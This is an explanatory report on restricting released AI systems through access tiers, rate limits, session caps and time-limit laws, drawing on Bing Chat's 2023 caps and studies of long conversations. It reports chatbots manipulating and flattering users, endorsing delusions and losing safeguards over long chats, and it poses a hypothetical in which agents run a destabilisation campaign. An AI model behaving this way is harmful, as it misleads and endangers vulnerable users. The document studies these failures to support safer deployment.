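# Restricting how AI systems may be used after release: caps, access tiers and context limits as safety measures

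## What a usage restriction is and how it could reduce harm

A usage restriction is a limit on who may use a released AI system, how much, for how long or for what. The provider, which is the company that runs the model and controls access to it, imposes the limit without changing the model. Many of these limits look like ordinary product rules, such as a maximum number of messages per day, a feature that only verified customers get, or a chat that ends after a set number of exchanges. Providers impose some limits simply because computing power costs money. They impose others in response to harm discovered only after release, as Microsoft did when it capped conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023. Medicine has used the same idea for longer. The US Food and Drug Administration can attach conditions of use to a risky drug through a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS).

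### Hosted models, sessions and context windows

Most people who talk to a chatbot are using a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers. The user's device only sends text and displays the reply. The text travels through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Because every request reaches the provider's servers, the provider can count requests, refuse them or close an account.

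A turn is one user message and the system's reply. A session is one continuous conversation. The model can read earlier turns in a session because each new request contains the whole conversation so far plus the latest message, as Anthropic's technical documentation explains in *Context windows*. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages and lists a window of a million tokens for the company's recent Claude models.

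A chat can continue after it fills the model's context window. For example, on paid plans with the relevant setting switched on, Claude summarises earlier messages to make room, and in most cases the conversation can continue indefinitely. A provider that wants sessions to end after, say, twenty turns therefore has to impose that limit deliberately. Clearing the session removes the conversation history from the model's input, so the model processes the next message without it.

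Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn input into output. Users can then run the model on their own hardware without sending requests to the original developer.

### Retraining, filtering and withdrawal

A provider with a risky model on its hands has other options. It can retrain the model, which alters the weights and so changes the replies that everyone receives. It can filter, which leaves the weights alone but checks each message or reply and blocks the ones whose content looks dangerous. Or it can withdraw the system altogether. A usage restriction leaves the model and the content of its replies as they were, and narrows the circumstances in which people can get them. (Withdrawal is arguably the extreme case, a restriction under which the number of permitted users is zero, but its costs are different enough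 that it makes sense to keep it apart.)

The main reason to use a restriction first is speed. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) borrows a distinction from cybersecurity between containment, which stops an incident from spreading, and remediation, which fixes the cause. A developer can close an account at once to contain an incident, but retraining a model to fix the cause takes time, as does testing whether the fix worked and whether it broke something else. Most usage restrictions are containment. They give the developer time to make a repair, but if no repair follows, the underlying fault is still there when the restriction is lifted.

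### The toolkit of O'Brien, Ee and Williams

The five groups of measures come from the same paper, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Many of the individual items come from an earlier list of deployment controls by Toby Shevlane and colleagues. The paper's starting point is that testing before release will miss some dangers, and that others will arise only after release, when users discover ways to get more out of a model than its developer did.

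A provider can impose user-based restrictions by blocking particular people or groups, or by allowing only users on an approved list. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT throughout Italy in 2023, after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. An approved list lets a provider cut off the general public during an emergency while keeping hospitals or energy companies connected.

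Access frequency limits cap the number of prompts per hour, calls the model makes to other software, total end users, or applications customers may build on the model.

Capability or feature restrictions take away part of what the system can do. The provider can shrink the context window, so that the model can no longer access earlier information, or reset the session after a certain number of prompts, though the paper says only that resets "might accomplish a similar goal". The group also covers limits on autonomy and on fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a customer's own data. It is broader than usage restrictions as defined above because it also includes output filtering and retraining to remove dangerous capabilities.

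Use-case restrictions forbid using a model for certain purposes. A provider might ban its use in applications where a failure could do serious harm, such as self-driving cars, or stop it from browsing the web. A ban on a purpose requires the provider to know who its customers are and what they are building.

The last group is shutdown. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, which hallucinated, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it, and they worry that companies will hesitate more to shut a model down once it is built into many other products. Milder measures can also disrupt customers. If a provider shrinks the context window, for example, any prompt that exceeds the new size stops working.

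In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a limit on how many prompts customers may send per hour had been holding back a risk that nobody had noticed. Enthusiasts had been building agents (programs that call the model repeatedly to pursue a goal), but the limit made these stall a few minutes into each hour. When the company raises the limit, the agents can run without stalling. Journalists then find agents of this kind running a campaign to destabilise a small country's government, and a second network is found stealing trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it had approved in advance, spends several months identifying the culprits and adding further controls, and then lifts the limit again.

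That case is hypothetical, as are the paper's other two. The paper describes what a developer could do and how it should prepare, but it includes no test of whether any of the tools reduces harm.

### The provider must control access

The toolkit applies only where the developer, or someone else upstream, keeps control over access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues call the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for models that anyone can download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) explains that a company that hosts its model can monitor use, limit request rates, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model, but loses all of these powers over any copy that somebody downloads. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody can recall weights after release.

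*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) places the remaining control over open models with the platforms that distribute them and the businesses that deploy them. O'Brien and colleagues add the cloud companies that rent out the hardware, since most large-scale use runs in their data centres. These parties could check customers or cut off a harmful service, but none of them can restrict someone running a small model on a home computer.

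Bengio and colleagues estimate that, as of early 2026, the leading open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent benchmarks. If that is right, even a provider that never releases weights can keep a capability from determined people only for months by restricting it on a hosted model, unless the provider's lead grows.

A usage restriction also works only if the company that controls the model is willing to enforce it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI models while they run, and found that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial use. But by Ansari's analysis, these mechanisms are ready only where the company deploying the model cooperates and the user trying to get around the control has low to medium capability.

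### Which part of the harm a restriction acts on

Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, define a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. For usage restrictions it helps to split likelihood into smaller parts:

expected harm = users exposed × uses per user × probability of harm per use × severity

All four quantities are averages over some period, such as a month, and a "use" can be a request or a whole session, depending on the harm. Each restriction mainly affects one or two of the factors, and each has no effect under some condition.

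| Restriction | Factor it mainly lowers | When it does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking users, or admitting only approved ones | Users exposed | The people at risk, or the people causing harm, are among those who still have access |
| Request limit or daily time limit | Uses per user | Harm comes from a single use, or from people who never reach the limit |
| Session cap or smaller context window | Probability of harm per use | Harm is as likely early in a conversation as late |
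| Limits on tools, autonomy or fine-tuning | Probability and severity | The harm lies in the text of the reply itself |
| Ban on high-stakes applications | Severity | The harm occurs in ordinary use |

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that last column. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 990,000 send 20 requests a month each and 10,000 send 1,020 each, for a total of 30 million requests. If one request in a million leads to a harm of fixed severity, the service causes 30 harmful events a month.

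Now the provider caps everyone at 100 requests a month. Only one user in a hundred is affected. Total requests fall to 20.8 million, and if every request carries the same risk, harmful events fall from 30 to about 21. But if all 30 events had come from the heavy users, perhaps because the harm is dependence that grows with use or because those users are running spam operations, the same cap would cut the events to about 3, assuming the risk per request stays the same. If all 30 had come from the light users, the cap would prevent none of them. A provider that knows only its total traffic and total number of incidents can't tell which case it is in, because those totals are the same in all three before the cap.

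The same reasoning applies to conversation length. If the chance of a harmful reply rises as a session goes on, a session cap lowers the average risk per turn by removing the riskiest turns. But users can start a new session when they reach the cap, so if the chance stays constant, the cap only splits the same number of turns into shorter sessions.

Limits on quantity are least effective against harms that need only one success. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of someone who obtains the design of a dangerous pathogen from a model. Disabling the account is the obvious first step, but if that person has already circulated the design, containment has failed and a restriction can only make a repeat less likely. In line with this, they suggest output filtering for biological and chemical designs, and frequency limits for harms such as mass-produced misinformation, where the damage grows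 with the volume.

The formula covers only harm on the restricted service. It leaves out any risk a user faces after hitting a limit and moving to a rival product.

### How often restrictions follow an incident

Restrictions are a fairly common response to AI incidents, at least among responses reported in the news. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They used one news article per entry. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted any reported responses from each article and sorted them into categories. It found a response in about seven out of ten entries and classified 6,893 records.

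Depending on the database, 19.5% to 25.2% of the classified records contained a "corrective or restrictive action", which is roughly 14% to 18% of all 9,705 entries. Legal and regulatory action was more common, at 33.5% to 44.6% of classified records. Press reports rarely described outright denial or avoidance (3.3% to 4.4%), though the press seldom covers a company that avoids a problem by staying silent.

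The figure for restrictive actions covers disabled features, suspended services and products that a company withdrew completely, as well as usage restrictions. The study does not report caps or access limits separately.

The labelling seems consistent but not very precise. Two people independently labelled a sample of 300 records, and the language model agreed with each of them more closely than they agreed with each other. But the people and the model all worked from the names of the categories without their definitions, so records near a boundary could be labelled either way. For instance, when the publisher of the technology site CNET temporarily paused its AI-written articles, the record received no restrictive label. A record about ChatGPT defaming a Norwegian man did receive one, because the article also mentioned that Apple had suspended an unrelated news-summary tool. Such errors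 matter less in a total over thousands of records, but they are a reason not to rely on the decimal places.

The more serious limit, which Popchanovska and colleagues stress themselves, is that their data record what the press reported, including promises. A report of a restriction does not show that the company carried it out, let alone that harm fell afterwards. To find that out, they propose linking each response to whether similar incidents recurred, how long the harm lasted and how quickly the service recovered.

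## Limits on conversation length and context

A session cap limits how many turns a conversation can have before the provider clears it and the user has to start again. Microsoft put one on its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and loosened it over the next four months. Whether a cap makes a chatbot safer depends on how the risk changes as a conversation goes on, and this differs between models and kinds of harm.

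### What happens at the cap

Each request to the model carries the whole conversation so far, so under a five-turn cap the fifth message arrives with four earlier exchanges attached. The service then accepts no more messages until the user clears the session, which Bing's users did by clicking a broom icon. The next message reaches the model without any history.

The reset deletes only the model's copy of the conversation. The user still remembers it and can retell any part of it.

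A provider can also shorten the context without telling the user. With a sliding window, the application sends the model only the most recent messages. According to a Microsoft developer guide, the screen can still show the older ones. Users may therefore assume that the model still has the whole conversation, whereas a session cap makes the loss of context clear.

A sliding window drops the oldest messages and keeps the newest, while a session cap deletes both. If the replies have started to go wrong, a sliding window leaves the bad ones in the model's input, and a session cap removes them. If someone mentions suicidal thoughts at the start and then talks about other things for hours, both methods delete that early disclosure.

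### Bing Chat in 2023

Microsoft opened a preview of its new Bing search engine in early February 2023, with a chat feature that had no limit on turns. Strange exchanges appeared within days. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot insisted the year was 2022 and told testers who disagreed to change their attitude. In a two-hour conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it declared its love for him and wrote that his spouse did not love him.

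Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, that replies could become repetitive or depart from the intended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. It suspected that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to match the tone of the messages it received. In Roose's column, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that the length of Roose's chat with Bing may have contributed to the chatbot's behavior and that the company might try limiting conversations.

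On 17 February Microsoft capped Bing chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day. It justified the caps in a second post, *The new Bing & Edge*, which said that the "vast majority" of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A spokesperson later added that 90% of sessions had fewer than 15 messages (Comeau, 2023, *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*).

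Those figures make the cap sound almost free, but they leave one session in ten with 15 messages or more. Even if Microsoft counted questions and replies separately, a session of that size runs to at least seven turns, so the cap would have cut it short. (The share without a cap was probably higher, because the count included several days when the cap was already in force.)

The original limits lasted four days. Microsoft's post of 21 February, *The new Bing and Edge*, raised them slightly, attributed the cap to a "handful of cases", and acknowledged that many users wanted longer chats back. The technology press reported the later changes. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* covers late February and early March, Endicott's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* (2023) covers mid-March, Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits*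 (2023) covers 25 March, and Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) covers June.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 120 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

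Microsoft was repairing the system during the same weeks. By 26 February it had rolled out a tagging system that helps the model distinguish between user input, search results and other parts of the context, according to gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023). Microsoft's release notes from around the start of March list new tone settings and a change to replies that had seemed "defensive or adversarial". When the cap rose to 10 turns, Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi credited engineers' "steady progress with quality of experience" in a tweet reproduced by Digital Trends (2023). gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* reported that the company introduced the 20-turn limit as a weekend test "to see how things go". This roughly matches the sequence of containment and repair that O'Brien and colleagues describe.

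By mid-March the cap stood at 15 turns, the length at which Microsoft had first reported trouble. It still prevented two-hour conversations, but any protection in ordinary long sessions now had to come from the repairs. In June, Microsoft also let users reopen and continue conversations that had hit the old limit. By September some users were asking for 40 or 50 turns to work on research papers. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, replied that "Nobody hits 30" and described the limit as mostly a way to throttle bots and remind users to start afresh on a new topic, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30* (2023).

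Microsoft never published evidence that the cap worked, although it had the means to test it. *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's April description of its safety measures, explains how the company simulated conversations, had GPT-4 label the harmful ones, and scored how well Bing avoided harmful content. The company updated these measurements whenever someone proposed a new safeguard. But the entry on the turn limit, "Limiting conversational drift", gives a reason for the cap and no result. Microsoft's revision (2024) repeats the entry without adding a result.

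Microsoft also never published how often replies went wrong at each turn, or how many people who hit the cap continued in a new session. Outsiders can't work out the cap's effect from Bing's calmer behaviour afterwards, because Microsoft introduced the cap, the tagging system and the tone settings within a few weeks of each other.

### How risk changes with length

Suppose a person wants 50 turns of conversation in a day, which was Bing's first daily limit. They can have them in one session or, under a five-turn cap, in ten. If p₁ is the probability of a harmful reply on turn 1 of a session, p₂ on turn 2 and so on, and the turns are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply in a session of n turns is

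1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Here are three invented patterns of risk:

| Risk per turn | One 50-turn session | Ten 5-turn sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None for 5 turns, then 0.1% | 4.4% | 0% |
| 0.1% throughout | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.2% for 5 turns, then 0.05% | 3.2% | 9.5% |

In the first pattern, the long session contains 45 risky turns, so its risk is 1 − 0.999⁴⁵, or about 4.4%. The short sessions all end before the risk begins. However, the benefit depends heavily on the length of the cap. A cap of 30 turns would split the 50 turns into sessions of 30 and 20, which still contain 40 risky turns in total, so the risk would only fall to 3.9%.

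Resets do not affect the risk if it is constant throughout a conversation. If it is highest at the start, perhaps because the model responds more carefully once it has seen signs of distress, resets roughly triple the risk. A provider therefore needs to know which pattern its model follows before it can tell whether a cap helps.

### Evidence that long conversations go worse

Spreading a task over several turns makes language models less reliable. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving school maths problems, and split each into pieces. A language model playing the user then revealed at most one piece per turn. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the 15 models tested performed 39% worse on average than when they received the whole instruction at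 once.

When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a list, the models scored 95% as well as they did on the original instruction, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the lower scores. The models had not lost much ability either, since performance in their best runs fell by only 16%. But the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. The models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full answer too early, and then rely on that answer even when it was wrong.

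This result supports session caps only weakly. In a smaller experiment, two models became less reliable as soon as the researchers spread the information over two turns, and using up to eight turns made little further difference. A five-turn cap would therefore leave the problem in place. Laban and colleagues do advise users to start again when a conversation goes badly, but with all their requirements gathered into one message, and a cap would force only the restart. The experiment also measured wrong answers on analytical tasks rather than harm.

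Researchers disagree about why models perform worse in multi-turn conversations. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a gap between what users mean and what models infer, rather than a lack of capability. Whatever the cause, training can apparently recover much of the lost performance. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to reach 92–100% of their single-turn performance, though they note that even frontier models still do worse over multiple turns.

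OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, ChatGPT might recommend a crisis line the first time a user brings up suicide, yet much later in the same conversation give an answer that violates the safeguards. OpenAI did not publish figures on how often this happens.

OpenAI responded by retraining the model and adding reminders to take a break, and its posts mention no cap on turns. Two months later, the company estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. If that estimate holds up outside OpenAI's own tests, it is a good argument for fixing a model rather than capping the length of its conversations.

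Tests still find that safety deteriorates in longer conversations in some settings. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) compared conversations of 11 and 101 turns and found that safety declined with length when the user applied persistent pressure, falling to as low as 15%.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. At each user message, the researchers gave a newer model the transcript up to that point and collected its reply. Another language model judged whether the reply showed behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or claiming romantic feelings. The main test included at most 20 messages of transcript. When the researchers added the 350 messages before those, the replies failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed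 suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%.

Adding 100 messages had smaller and more mixed effects. Delusional replies rose by about 4 percentage points and replies suggesting a personal relationship by about 6, while replies that discouraged harm fell by about 4. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user, showed no detectable change, and neither did replies that facilitated harm. (The judging model matched human labels about 78% of the time, so differences of a few points deserve some caution.)

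Models failed 30.0% of the time with no more than 20 messages of history, or roughly ten turns. On these conversations, a ten-turn cap might therefore remove the extra 11 points but leave most of the failures. The choice of model made far more difference than the length. GPT-4o gave delusional replies in 50.3% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4 in 15.6%. Moore and colleagues selected harmful stretches of conversation, so none of these rates applies to ordinary chats.

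A related study, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), suggests why length might matter. It analysed 390,447 messages from 19 users, probably largely the same transcripts, and estimated how much a delusional message from either side raised the odds of later ones. The largest accumulated influence was the chatbot's on itself. On average, its earlier messages roughly tripled the odds of a delusional reply. Sycophancy may persist in a similar way. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) cites earlier research in which models that had given in to a user's claim often kept agreeing in later turns.

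A reset breaks this kind of loop, because the chatbot's earlier replies are no longer in its input. But it leaves the user's beliefs as they were. In Mehta and colleagues' model, a delusional message from the user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, so someone who is still convinced could bring the delusion back with the first message of a new session. (The study found statistical patterns over time in the chats of very few people, and it can't establish cause.)

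### When remembering protects better than forgetting

Some models become safer as a conversation goes on. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tracked how often models intervened for safety in conversations where the user moved from mild to moderate distress and then to talk of harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 intervened 67% of the time at the first sign of mild distress and almost always by turn 8. The rates for two open-weight models, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, stayed near zero.

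*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes one such conversation. After first offering help, the model kept offering it as the delusion continued, and by turn 12 it was urging the user to call emergency services immediately. A five-turn cap would have wiped the conversation twice before then. Models that behave like this fit the third pattern in the table above, and capping their conversations could do harm. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) distinguishes four trajectories among the models it tested, which is a reason to doubt that one cap could suit them all.

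OpenAI had recognised the problem in its August 2025 post. It wanted the model to respond appropriately even if someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and then opened another. In May 2026 it responded with "safety summaries", which *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes as short factual notes about earlier signs of risk that can inform replies in later conversations.

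A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. OpenAI keeps them for a limited, unspecified time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. For now they cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier context it should draw on, and how long the model should take it into account. OpenAI distinguishes the notes from ChatGPT's general memory, which personalises replies.

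The company tested the updates on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations:

| OpenAI's internal test | Improvement in safe responses: suicide and self-harm | Improvement in safe responses: harm to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

Only the second row bears on resets, because it covers risk that carries over from one chat to the next. The improvements within a single conversation came from a package of updates that included new training, so they don't measure the effect of the summaries alone. OpenAI also gives no starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean that safe replies rose from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe. All the tests used deliberately difficult cases, and the company reports no outcomes for actual users.

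Carrying information forward has its own drawbacks. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A mistaken note could affect a person's unrelated conversations, whereas a session cap carries nothing into later ones. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences between everyday replies with and without summaries. It did not report how often the system writes a note about someone at no risk.

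Deleting the model's earlier replies helps when they are the source of the danger, as with Bing's confusion or a chatbot that keeps repeating its endorsement of a delusion. But when the danger comes from the user's condition or intentions, deleting the history can leave the model answering an innocent-looking question with no record that the user said an hour earlier that they wanted to die.

Delusional conversations involve both dangers. A provider could clear the transcript and still pass a short note about the user's risk to the next session. *AI Psychosis* (2026) offers some indirect support for this, since giving the model a score of how delusional the user's language had become substantially weakened the escalation. OpenAI's post reports no test of safety summaries combined with a session cap, so it is unclear whether a note of a few sentences would preserve enough of what the reset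 removes.

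## Daily time limits and break reminders

A time limit restricts the total time people spend with a chatbot. A session cap does little to reduce that total, because people can start a new conversation straight away. Providers and lawmakers who favour time limits, or milder reminders to take a break, mostly worry that long hours with a chatbot make people dependent on it and draw them away from other people. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of a time limit on a chatbot. The nearest evidence comes from trials that changed something else about chatbot use, and from limits on video games, social media and phones.

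### Who sets the limit, and who can override it

A hard limit stops the service after a set amount of use in a day, or during set hours (a curfew), and the user cannot override it. Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional characters, briefly limited minors to two hours a day in 2025 before it ended open-ended chat for them. A curfew may only shift use to other hours, but that could still help if the harm is lost sleep.

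Other limits are optional. The user or a parent sets them, and the software enforces them. A reminder is weaker still, because it interrupts the user with a message but lets them choose whether to continue.

ChatGPT has had break reminders since 4 August 2025. MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT* (2025) describes them as "gentle reminders" that tell users how long they have been using the service and suggest taking a break.

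A year later OpenAI launched a version for minors that combines reminders with optional limits. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically moves users into it if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its age-estimation system estimates that they are under 18. Teenagers see break reminders and regular cues that ChatGPT is an AI. Parents who have linked their account to their child's can set a curfew called "Quiet Hours". Teenagers or parents can also schedule "Study Hours", when ChatGPT by default guides the student through a problem step by step, but these don't limit how long the teenager can use it.

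In its announcement, OpenAI does not say how often the break reminders appear and mentions no daily maximum. If a parent never links an account or sets Quiet Hours, the only time-related protection is a message suggesting a break.

### What the reminder laws require

California, New York and China all require chatbots that offer companionship to give users reminders. The final rules differ in which users they cover and what the reminders must contain.

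California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a company that knows a user is a minor to show a notice, by default, at least every three hours during a continuing interaction. The notice must remind the user to take a break and remind them that the chatbot is not human. An earlier version of the bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, would have required reminders for every user, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that.

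New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires a notice telling all users of AI companions that they are not communicating with a human, but does not require the notice to mention a break.

China's measures apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, but not to work assistants, customer service or educational tools. After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must remind the user to pay attention to how long they have been using the service, according to a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The December 2025 draft was slightly stronger because it would have required providers to ask users to take a break (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

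Latham & Watkins' English summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), describes the two-hour reminder as required only for users who show signs of dependence. In City-Yuwa's translation, the reminder applies to all users, and signs of dependence trigger a separate notice that the content comes from an AI.

| Law | In force | Who gets the reminder | When | Required message |
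| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Users the company knows are minors | At least every three hours of continuing interaction | Take a break; the chatbot is not human |
| New York, § 1702 | 5 November 2025 | All users | At the start (no more than once a day), then at least every three hours | The user is not communicating with a human |
| China, Article 18 | 15 July 2026 | All users | Every two hours of continuous use | Pay attention to time spent |

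None of these laws caps anyone's use. China's measures come closest by requiring providers to offer a mode for minors with time-limit settings, but they do not specify a number of hours.

The intervals are also long, and they count continuous use rather than daily use. Someone who talks to a companion for an hour and fifty minutes in the morning, again in the afternoon and again at night spends five and a half hours with it without reaching any of the three thresholds. That person would see a notice in New York at the start of the day's first conversation, but the law in California and China would not require a timed reminder.

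### Whether more use causes more harm

A time limit makes sense as a safety measure if more time with an AI system causes more harm, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week trial with 981 participants. They asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three formats (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal).

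By the end of the study, participants who had spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialised less with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for each person's scores near the start.

But the researchers did not randomise how much time people spent with the chatbot, and participants chose how far to go beyond five minutes. Someone having a bad month might have talked to it more for that reason, and adjusting for how they felt at the start would not rule that out.

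Suppose people having a lonely month chat for 40 minutes a day, everyone else chats for 10, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone's loneliness. The heavy users will still be lonelier on average. A 10-minute daily cap would cut their use by three quarters and leave them just as lonely. If the conversations had instead been some comfort, the cap would leave them lonelier.

The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Participants' average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did the time they spent socialising, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

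Participants also used chatbots only briefly, averaging 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.65 minutes. Applying the results to a two-hour limit therefore means extrapolating to people who use chatbots at least four times as much as anyone in the study.

Surveys suggest that what people use a chatbot for matters as much as how long they use it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that more intensive chatbot use went with higher well-being overall, but people who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found no significant direct relationship between session length and loneliness among users of companion chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed Character.AI users about a year apart, linked sustained companionship use to less contact with other people and, through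 that, to lower well-being. All three studies are observational, so their results could partly reflect lonely people seeking out chatbots. If they are right about purpose, a daily time limit would restrict a student revising for an exam as much as someone who has stopped seeing friends.

### A trial that took chatbots away

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and paid both groups to do so. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent during the ban.

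Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect that would move someone from the middle of the group to roughly the 46th percentile for loneliness. That group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. The researchers detected no change in their emotional state, broader well-being or hours of work. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among those who answered a follow-up survey.

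Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, so the benefit probably did not come from ending intense relationships with chatbots. Some said they had started asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

This is better evidence of causation than Fang and colleagues' correlations, but it has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and they had all agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. Dropout was also higher in the one-day group, where 74% completed the final survey, compared with 86% in the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they reweighted the data to account for this difference.

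The trial tested abstention, and its effect may not carry over to a cap. Daily time made no detectable difference to the effect on loneliness, although the people with the highest daily use should have benefited most from stopping if each extra minute did some harm. People who had owned a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more. These results are some evidence against aiming a limit at people with the highest daily totals, but they are not decisive, because participants estimated their own daily time and the researchers had planned the sample to detect an overall effect about three times as large as the one they found.

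Trials that gave people a companion chatbot have produced mixed results. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports no overall effect on loneliness in that trial. It also describes a six-week study in which college students assigned a wellness-oriented companion had better well-being than students without the app.

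In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. Over a month, versions that sought a relationship had no discernible effect on emotional or social health compared with versions that avoided one. They improved people's mood in the moment by about 2.5 percentage points, but this benefit faded with repeated sessions. These trials changed which product people used or how it behaved, and none compared two hours of use a day with four.

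### Limits imposed on games

Governments have restricted children's gaming time for much longer. In November 2019 China limited minors to 90 minutes of online games on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heavy gaming became rarer afterwards. It analysed more than 7 billion hours of play from over 2 billion accounts in China, across tens of thousands of games, and counted an account as a heavy player if it was active for more than four hours a day, six days a week.

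Heavy play did not fall after the rules began. An account was 1.14 times as likely as before to be played heavily in any given week. The researchers had decided in advance to disregard any change smaller than a doubling, so they did not treat this as a meaningful increase.

However, the data did not show which accounts belonged to minors or which companies had enforced the limits. Adults' play could have masked a fall in children's play, especially if children held only a small share of the accounts. The study is therefore good evidence that the mandate did not reduce heavy gaming across this part of the market, but weaker evidence about the effect on a child whose game does switch off after 90 minutes.

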